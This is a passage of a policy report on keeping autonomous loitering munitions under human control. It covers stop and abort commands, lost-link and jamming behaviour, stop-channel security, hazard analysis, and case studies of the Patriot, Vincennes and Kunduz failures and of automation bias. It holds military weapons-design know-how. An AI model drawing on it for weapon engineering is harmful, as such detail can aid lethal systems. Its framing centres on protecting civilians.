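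Returning to approval mode keeps the weapon useful while people find out what went wrong. CNAS reports that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. The switch has to cover attacks already under way. Otherwise a supervisor could put all four munitions in approval mode and believe that none will strike without permission, while one that is already diving completes its attack.

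A supervisor who suspects a shared software fault or an unlawful order should halt the whole group. But on a ship under missile attack, a complete halt could kill the crew. The widest stop command there should probably switch the guns to approval mode instead, and the supervisor should also be able to reject individual targets, such as an airliner.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons provides for testing each new or revised "operating state". Every kind of stop creates at least one such state. Testers should try each stop command in every phase of flight, including midway through a dive and while another command is still taking effect.

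### Limits that work without a supervisor

Some protection has to work when nobody can send the weapon a stop command. Its own software can enforce the commander's limits on area, time and number of attacks.

The software has to act before the munition reaches a boundary. At 40 m/s, the munition travels 120 m during a 3 s abort. If its position estimate may also be wrong by 100 m, it should turn back 220 m inside the line. In the ambulance case, this margin shrinks the search area from 25 to about 21 square kilometres. If the munition loses satellite navigation and its position becomes less certain, the margin has to grow. The time limit needs a margin too. An attack lasts 50 s in the example, so the munition should not select a new target during the last 50 s of the search period.

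A loitering munition can attack only once, so a cap on the number of attacks is useful mainly for a group. Suppose the commander sets the cap at one attack, and the supervisor must check the result before the next. The software must count an attack when a munition commits to it. If it counted impacts instead, the other three munitions could all start attacks in the 50 s before the first one hit.

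Limits can be strict enough to make live supervision unnecessary. CNAS describes the CAPTOR, an American sea mine introduced in 1979 that sat on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

A weapon also has to stop being dangerous when its time limit expires. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS doesn't define its terms for this, but the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines does. A self-destructing mine blows itself up, a self-neutralising one makes itself inoperable, and a self-deactivating one stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. The last two leave behind explosives that someone could find.

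The same protocol shows how to write a measurable requirement. No more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines it covers may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as mines after 120 days. Each mine therefore needs a backup mechanism. If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail at most 1 time in 100. A specification for a loitering munition can likewise require a deadline, a maximum failure rate and a backup mechanism, but the deadline needs to be in minutes. It should also define where the munition may destroy itself, because an explosion above a village could harm the people whom the deadline is meant to protect.

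Under the American rule, a weapon outside its limits must end the engagement or request input from the operator. Designers can choose either response for when the link to the operator works, but if the link fails, the weapon must end the engagement because it can't reach the operator.

That rule may not last in its present form. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had given the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. The order is dated 5 June 2026, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year after the rewrite, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned about the risks of a rapid revision and described the existing directive as ensuring that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination".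 A programme that needs those properties should write them in full into its own specification, so that they still apply if the directive changes.

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues in the CNAS paper against requiring live supervision and a stop function for every weapon. He gives the example of the American dispenser that scatters 40 submunitions, which strike within seconds of release. Supervising each one would take 40 operators. He also warns that commanders might respond to such a requirement by using unguided weapons, which could harm more civilians. His argument is convincing for a weapon released over a group of tanks that a person has just identified. It is weaker for a munition that searches for an hour, because its supervisor has time to act and the commander's information gets older.

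The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would leave room for Work's view. It would require a means for people to disengage or deactivate weapons, but would exempt a weapon that operates without continuous monitoring if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could object within 30 days. The exemption at least requires a comparison with a supervised weapon, and a reviewer could ask for that comparison under any rules.

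### What to do when the link is lost

In veto mode, an attack may normally go ahead if the munition receives no stop command. But jamming can also keep a stop command from arriving. To distinguish a jammed link from a supervisor who has chosen not to intervene, the control station can send the munition a short signal, usually called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the munition treats the link as lost.

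The designer has to choose how many heartbeats in a row the munition must miss before it breaks off an attack. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and the link drops 10% of them at random. A munition that breaks off after two missed heartbeats in a row will needlessly abort about 36% of its 50 s attacks, while one that waits for three will abort about 4%. Waiting longer makes the weapon more reliable, but it leaves less time to abort after a real loss of the link. Whatever the number, the munition has to detect the loss and break off before its last abort point.

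It then has four main options:

| Behaviour | When it is defensible | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The commander has established that anything the weapon can hit will be a lawful target, or a person has just approved this one | It strikes someone who arrived after the link failed |
| Hold | The link is likely to return and there is fuel to wait | It runs out of fuel, or the enemy shoots it down |
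| Return | It can land or crash safely in a known place | It brings a live warhead back towards its own side |
| Self-neutralise | It cannot return, or the enemy might capture it | It falls on someone, or leaves explosives behind |

How a weapon should respond to a lost link depends first on whether the commander is relying on the supervisor to keep the attack lawful. If so, the weapon must not begin a new attack without a link, and it should break off any attack that the supervisor has not reviewed. Fuel, weather and the ground below then determine whether it should hold, return or neutralise itself. It can also do these in sequence. For example, a munition could climb and hold for three minutes in case the link returns, then fly to an empty field that the commander chose before launch and make its warhead safe there.

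Making weapons break off an attack when they lose their communications link has a serious military drawback. An enemy who learns of the rule can protect a convoy with a jammer, which may be cheaper than shooting the munitions down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) observes that autonomy is especially valuable where communications fail, and that the fragility of current AI models is most dangerous there. A force that wants its weapons to attack despite jamming has to protect civilians in other ways, by setting tighter limits or having a person approve the particular target before the link is lost.

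Proposed American rules for lost links leave designers considerable freedom. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a weapon is degraded, jammed or under attack. This suits a turret with a crew beside it, but nobody can take manual control of a distant munition over a jammed radio, so its fail-safe has to be a behaviour stored on board. The bill also requires the mechanisms only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could leave out the receiver and then argue that a stop function was inappropriate.

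*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill included methods for intervention or termination and fail-safes for manual control. A contractor should check what happened to that draft before relying on it.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Lost radio links have become routine in the war in Ukraine. Both sides use large numbers of small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jammers near the target can cut the pilot's control in the last few hundred metres, and hills or buildings may block the signal when the drone flies low. Manufacturers have responded with modules that steer the drone at the end of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the module keeps the drone pointed at it without further radio contact.

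Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Given how much autonomy raises the success rate, few commanders will accept a rule that every drone must turn back when jamming starts.

If the link fails while a drone is homing in on a marked vehicle, its pilot can no longer call off the attack. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, but having software choose the vehicle too is not a large step. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself.

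Jamming can move the last point at which an autonomous munition can be stopped from just short of the target to the edge of the jammed zone. In the ambulance case, the stop command arrives after 34 s, when the munition is 640 m from the ambulance. If a jammer near the ambulance blocks commands within 1,000 m, the munition enters the jammed zone after 25 s, while the supervisor is still assessing the picture. A 47 s deadline on the screen would then be wrong. The display should calculate the deadline from the expected reach of jamming, and the stop requirement should specify the jamming under which it must be met.

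Designers can preserve the supervisor's veto in a few ways. The munition can circle outside the jammed zone until a person has approved the target. It can break off the attack if the link fails before the supervisor has answered. Or it can trail a thin optical fibre, as many drones in Ukraine now do. Radio jamming does not affect a fibre, so the pilot can keep the video feed and the controls until impact. But the fibre adds weight, limits range and may snag or break, so it suits a direct flight to a known place better than a long circling search.

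### Protecting the stop channel

The stop channel includes everything between the supervisor's button and the parts of the weapon that obey it. An enemy may want to block a stop command so that the attack harms civilians and discredits the attacker, or fake one so that the weapon does nothing. Accidents can also block a command or produce a false one. The American directive requires protection against tampering and cyber attack in proportion to the harm that interference could do.

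**Separation** keeps a targeting fault from disabling the stop. The software that misclassified the ambulance as a troop carrier should not also control whether the order to spare it takes effect. A small, simple computer with its own receiver can control the fuze and, if necessary, the steering. Similarly, a safety officer at a missile test range can destroy a stray missile through a flight termination system that works independently of the missile's guidance. The stop should also set the weapon to "do not fire" and keep it there. This avoids the fault in Arkin's logic table, where an override reversed whatever permission was in force.

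**Authentication** lets the weapon check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and is not a replay of an earlier order. The checks can be lighter for stops that are easy to reverse. A false "hold" wastes a few minutes, while a false "self-destruct" destroys the weapon and a false "resume" may kill people. But a ship's gun needs stronger checks on "hold" orders, because even a brief false hold could kill the crew.

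**Redundancy** gives the stop command a second route to the weapon. As with a second classifier, a second link helps only if it does not fail together with the first, so the two should not share an antenna, a battery or a frequency that one jammer can cover. Nayak and colleagues propose a simple scale for the stop path of cyber weapons that also works for physical ones. A weapon scores 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Most munitions with a radio link would score about 0.5.

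A reviewer should give the stop path its own pass mark rather than average this score with others, because a good manual and thorough records cannot make up for a stop command that fails. In the same paper, Nayak and colleagues combine the stop score with scores for understanding, prediction, time and auditing, using weights that they call illustrative. With those weights, a system that scores 0.60 for its stop path and perfectly on the other four reaches 0.88. That is just above their example threshold of 0.875, even though their own reasoning implies that the stop score should be about 0.93.

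**Confirmation** shows the supervisor whether the stop has worked. The screen should distinguish between "sent", "received" and "breaking off", and should show "breaking off" only once the munition's measured course has changed. In the ambulance case, the supervisor gives the order at 32 s, and confirmation should appear by 36 s. If it doesn't, the station should automatically repeat the order at once over another link, so that the supervisor can turn to the other three munitions. Orders sent at 32, 36, 40 and 44 s would arrive at 34, 38, 42 and 46 s, all before the last abort point.

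### The hazard analysis

American programmes have a standard method for finding such weaknesses, MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The directive on autonomous weapons refers to it. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an edition amended in September 2023 as current, so contractors should check the 2012 wording against the amended one.

The method has eight steps. The programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, looks for ways to reduce it, applies them and verifies that they work. The responsible authority then formally accepts the remaining risk, and the programme keeps managing it for as long as the system is in service.

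A risk combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Any accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels. The risk is high if the accident is likely to happen at some time in the life of a single weapon, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if it is so improbable that the programme can assume it won't happen, which generally means less than one chance in a million. A hazard that can kill therefore never counts as low risk. The programme can get the risk below medium only by eliminating the hazard, and the standard specifies that training and warnings do not eliminate a hazard.

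The standard ranks the remedies from most to least effective, as follows for the ambulance:

1. Choose a design without the hazard, such as a munition that attacks only vehicles a person has selected.
2. Change the design to reduce the risk, for example by making the approach slower.
3. Add an engineered feature, such as an automatic abort when a sensor detects a possible red cross.
4. Add a warning, such as an alert on the supervisor's screen.
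5. Rely on procedures and training.

A supervisor's veto depends heavily on the last two. The standard advises against using procedures and training as the only protection from a catastrophic hazard. A programme that presents the supervisor as its main safeguard should therefore explain why it could not do more with the first three.

Software is rated on its own scale, based partly on whether anyone can intervene in time. It is "autonomous" if nobody can, and "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and prevent the accident. If a munition's time budget is too short for a stop command to work, its software is therefore autonomous, even if the control station has a stop button. For software that could kill, both categories require the most thorough checks, covering requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety tests. A programme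 that skips any of them must record a high risk, and its manager has to decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

The standard requires this separate treatment because past data cannot reliably predict how often new software will fail. A 2018 talk at NDIA, an American defence industry association, described the cautious practice of assuming that software always fails unless evidence shows otherwise. Under that rule, a second stop program adds nothing to the safety calculation until someone has tested it.

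A stop command can also be dangerous when every part works. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis (2021)*, a thesis on improving the standard's risk matrix, uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding control actions that are unsafe in context. For a stop command, the analyst would ask what happens if nobody sends it, if it arrives after the last abort point, if it ends too soon and the munition resumes its attack, or if it diverts the munition onto a house. The last two are easy to miss if the analyst only checks whether the radio works.

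Neither method covers every purpose of a stop command. The standard defines an accident as unintentional, so an attack on ambulances that a commander knowingly ordered does not count as a hazard. To stop such an attack, the supervisor needs the authority to halt it as well as a reliable stop button.

### Who may stop and who may resume

A supervisor who has to ask permission will often be too late. If contacting the commander takes 20 s, the stop command for the ambulance arrives 4 s after the impact. Even a junior supervisor should therefore be able to stop any attack, or the whole group of munitions, without asking. Likewise, on military firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, but only the person in charge may let shooting start again.

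Commanders may reasonably object that a nervous or mistaken supervisor could ruin an operation. A wrongful halt might let an enemy column escape and kill soldiers the next day. Such a mistake does less harm if the supervisor's first options are narrow and reversible, such as rejecting one target or holding one munition. If wrongful halts are frequent, the commander can retrain or replace the supervisor afterwards. Requiring the supervisor to get permission before halting an attack would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also make the veto useless in the attacks where time is shortest.

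Supervisors also need to know that an honest mistake will not end their careers. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal. It does not extend that protection to decisions to stop an attack, so an armed force should add it to its own orders.

Resuming an attack should be harder than stopping one, because checking first only causes delay. If the supervisor rejects a vehicle as a target, it should stay off limits until someone has new evidence about it. If the supervisor halts the group because of a suspected malfunction, the commander should resume only after an engineer has found the cause or ruled out a fault shared across the group. If the supervisor halts the group because the order seemed unlawful, the commander who gave it should not be able to restart the weapons alone. A more senior commander should decide, with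 legal advice.

Several people may have stopped the same weapon for different reasons. In factories, each worker who repairs a machine puts a personal padlock on its switch, and nobody can restart it until every lock is off. A weapon's software can likewise keep a separate hold for each person who stops it. If one of them is killed or cannot be reached, a procedure can let a senior officer release that person's hold.

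Before the mission, the force should record the name of each person who holds these powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* would require procedures to identify everyone responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force with such weapons. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), missile defence would be exempt. The Coons and Reed bill covers "unintended or illegal behavior", whereas the American directive mentions only unintended behaviour. The bill would therefore widen the grounds for stopping a weapon to include cases where it carries out an illegal order exactly as intended.

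### Stop functions for the ambulance case

| Function | What the munitions do | Who can start it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject target | Divert, or disarm if it is too late to divert; all four avoid the vehicle | Supervisor | Supervisor, with new evidence |
| Hold one munition | It climbs and circles without selecting targets | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Approval mode for all four | Break off unapproved attacks; propose targets and wait | Supervisor or commander | Commander, with the supervisor's agreement |
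| Halt all four | Break off all attacks and circle at separate heights | Supervisor or commander | Commander after a fault check; a more senior commander if the order is in doubt |
| Lost link | Break off, hold for 3 minutes, then fly to the chosen field and disarm | Automatic after three missed heartbeats | Supervisor, if the link returns before disarming |
| End of area, time or fuel limit | Break off, fly to the chosen field and disarm | Automatic | Nobody during this mission |

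The supervisor should first reject the attack on the ambulance, because it has the earliest deadline. The supervisor should then switch all four munitions to approval mode, because it is not yet clear why the first one selected an ambulance, and the others may be about to make the same mistake.

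## Why supervisors fail to intervene

A supervisor can have enough time, clear information and a working stop command, and still let an unlawful attack go ahead. Official inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the attack on an Afghan hospital in 2015 describe how people missed or misread facts that should have stopped them. Experiments on people who work with automated advice partly explain these errors.

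### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed both airmen, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

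Several things had gone wrong before the crew looked at the symbol. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world rather than just those Iraq had, so a descending jet could match it. The Tornado's transponder had a fault the crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

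It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. They had about one minute to decide according to the RAF inquiry, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may be measured from different events, such as the first appearance of the track and the moment it became urgent. Reports of a weapon's decision time should therefore state which event it is measured from. The ministry also describes the crew as launching the missile, which makes this as much a wrong decision to fire as a failure to veto.

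After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that the Navy told White's father it was probably over within four seconds.

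A Central Command summary in the AI Incident Database differs on one point. In that version, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In both versions, the improvised hold was dangerous because the order that lifted it also released the weapon. The mode the Army calls semi-automatic, in which the Patriot needs human approval to fire, would have let commanders check the target again, but Hawley considers ballistic missiles too fast for it.

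### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot system's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. By comparison, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within range of some 60 Patriot units. These flights created possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

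The board identified three shortfalls. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Army had also trained operators to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

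John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied how crews operated the Patriot missile system at the Army's request. He found a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not reflect this. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

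Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also doubts that any training makes people reliable at this job, which requires staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he was not a neutral judge of whether his warning had been right, but later events support him. When the Army tested improved software with a retrained unit, he reports, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

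The RAF inquiry shows that the crew's state of mind was not solely to blame. Most of the contributory factors it identified concern equipment, codes, routes and instructions. By the time the crew had to judge the symbol, these failures had left them with almost nothing that might have contradicted it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The sensors on the American cruiser Vincennes gave accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board, as *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* recounts.

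The airliner was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system measured this correctly. But when the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after that report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Three others in the control room also believed the airliner was descending, though they may not have reached that belief independently.

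The crew had also labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. An operator had pointed the identification query at the airport, and it did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. The equipment may therefore have picked up a military code from a different aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the room questioned the fighter label.

The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. By this account, people who expected an attack interpreted the numbers as signs of one. A supervisor who expects troop carriers may likewise mistake a faint red cross for a unit marking.

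Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain in his endorsement of the report. He argued that the altitude error was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a gunfight and ignoring warnings. The captain also had only about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the investigators' figure quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

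Yet Crowe also recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and separating crucial information on the display from the rest. The crew had the correct altitude, and three minutes would have been enough time in a quiet room to work out from the changing numbers whether it was rising or falling, but they had to do this in the middle of a battle.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

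An American AC-130 gunship supporting US special forces and Afghan troops fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The gunship had a full crew, and the attack involved no autonomous weapon. The crew had mistaken the hospital, a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, Doctors Without Borders), for a Taliban-held building about 400 m away. MSF had given US commanders the hospital's coordinates well before the attack.

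General John Campbell, who ordered the inquiry that U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) documents, gave this timeline at a briefing in November 2015:

| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:07 a.m. | The crew sends the target's coordinates to headquarters. They are the hospital's, but nobody there matches them with the no-strike list |
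| 2:08 a.m. | The gunship opens fire |
| 2:20 a.m. | MSF reaches an officer at headquarters by telephone |
| 2:37 a.m. | Commanders realise the mistake; the gunship has already stopped firing |

According to a review by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), published the same month, the attacks lasted about an hour. MSF counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The US military disciplined 16 service members (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*).

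According to Campbell's timeline, the warning took 17 minutes to get from the officer who answered the telephone to the people who could act on it, which was too late to save anyone. A minute before the first shot, headquarters already had the information that could have prevented the attack. Software can compare a pair of coordinates with a list in a fraction of a second, but that night the comparison depended on a person thinking to make it.

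The crew also overruled a correct instrument reading. The coordinates at first led the gunship's sensors to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that fitted the verbal description and settled on the hospital. Later, from a closer orbit, the same coordinates led to the right building, but the crew kept to the hospital. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) quotes General Joseph Votel of Central Command as saying that those involved did not know they were striking a medical facility. The case shows that a supervisor's judgement does not always improve on the machine's, because people who may trust a machine too much can be just as attached to their own first guess.

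### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated both forms in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. All of them could also read instruments that were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

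The first figure matters more in veto mode, because a supervisor may stop looking for problems when the munition reports none. But the experiment tested students on a desktop task in the 1990s, so its exact percentages do not carry over to a military control room.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too heavily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it does not prove that a short course causes over-reliance. Armed forces still have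 reason to check whether a half-day introduction to a weapon has that effect on their supervisors.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed participants brief images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to kill. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, even though they had seen the images themselves, and their accuracy fell substantially.

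Soldiers are also prone to this bias. *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) tested military cadets, who played drone operators weighing enemy targets against the risk to civilians. An AI system that favoured attacking and one that favoured restraint both influenced the cadets' choices in the hard cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either system. The bias can therefore prevent attacks as well as cause them, depending on which the software favours.

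*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to an outcome. It measures the share of uncertainty about the outcome that the human resolves, beyond what the machine has already determined. A supervisor who always accepts the machine's choice has a share of zero. In the paper's weapon examples, the human's share is often low, even when the human has major functions. The model assumes stable conditions and leaves out time pressure. A supervisor who stopped attacks at random would also score well, so the measure is better suited to identifying supervisors in name only than to assessing the judgement of those with real influence.

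### Falling vigilance, lost skill and silence

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied this kind of boredom since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about one in six of these longer jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

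The rarity of unlawful attacks makes this worse. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If 1 engagement in 200 is unlawful, as in the earlier example, a supervisor is looking for something even rarer and is in at least as bad a position.

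Skills also fade when a machine does the work. The clearest recent evidence comes from a study of experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). In examinations done without AI, they found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Weapon supervisors face a similar danger because the software usually recognises vehicles for them, and they must do it unaided when it fails. Hawley adds that operators who have been out of the loop are slower to notice something abnormal and to take control.

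A supervisor who notices something wrong may still say nothing. Stopping an attack means contradicting the software, and often the commander and colleagues who expect the attack to go ahead. Airline crews have had the same problem. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error and found that in 31 of them a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. On the USS Vincennes one officer did speak up, but only made a suggestion, which others could ignore. A stop command is more effective because it takes effect before the supervisor has to persuade anyone.

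### Brief checks in Gaza and Iran

The best-known reports of hurried human checks involve systems that only recommend targets and so are not autonomous weapons. They are relevant here because a check can become a formality even when no attack can happen until a human approves it.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described his role as a "stamp of approval". The Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently.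 Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the army's records.

Twenty seconds is long enough for some checks. The supervisor in the ambulance case has 15 seconds to assess the target, which may be enough to see a red cross on a vehicle. But nobody can establish in that time whether a named man belongs to an armed group, because an image doesn't show membership. The officer also said that he handled dozens of targets a day. At 60 a day, 20 seconds each adds up to only 20 minutes of work, so if his account is accurate, the pressure came from the organisation's demand for targets rather than from an immediate threat such as an incoming missile.

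There is less evidence from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that the Maven Smart System had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, and that US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the same month that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Neither the Post nor Cooper said how long a person spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets beforehand, so the rate does not show how long each check took.

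A longer check might not have prevented the strike on a girls' school in Minab, the war's most notorious error. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry traced the strike to outdated target data, and the newspaper attributed the error to that data rather than to AI. A reviewer who compares a target with the same outdated file will confirm the mistake, however long they take.

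### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Some evidence supports exposing supervisors to automation failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Those who had met rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, but some people still followed wrong advice despite the training. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Defense Science Board asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises", as Hawley reports. Ten years later, he noted that the Army had added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and people still moved on before they became proficient.

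Planted test cases give supervisors practice at spotting rare unlawful targets. The control station occasionally shows an invented ambulance among the real targets, and the supervisor learns at once whether they caught it. Airport scanners do this with images of weapons. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards, though people who search more eagerly also raise more false alarms. In live operations, planted cases must never take time away from real alerts, and supervisors must never dismiss a real ambulance as another test. The station should therefore insert the cases only when no engagement is under way, treat every stop as genuine and reveal the test afterwards.

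Long-standing and fairly solid evidence supports limiting shift length. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline in vigilance. With eight-hour duty periods, a force using this schedule would need six people a day instead of three to fill one seat around the clock. Each handover also creates a gap in knowledge, so the outgoing supervisor should stay until any current engagement is over. According to the American Society of International Law, fatigue was among the causes of the Kunduz attack. Rest rules for supervisors will do little good if the people planning the mission or running the headquarters are tired.

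Another measure is to ask for the human's judgement before showing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. But recording a first answer is not enough, because participants in the studies by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first, and many still deferred to the machine. A display that shows the picture before the label could also have the supervisor choose "military", "protected" or "unsure". Any answer but "military" would immediately put the munition on hold, before the label "troop carrier" could change the supervisor's mind. Nobody has shown that this works with trained supervisors, but it removes the step at which people in the experiments went wrong.

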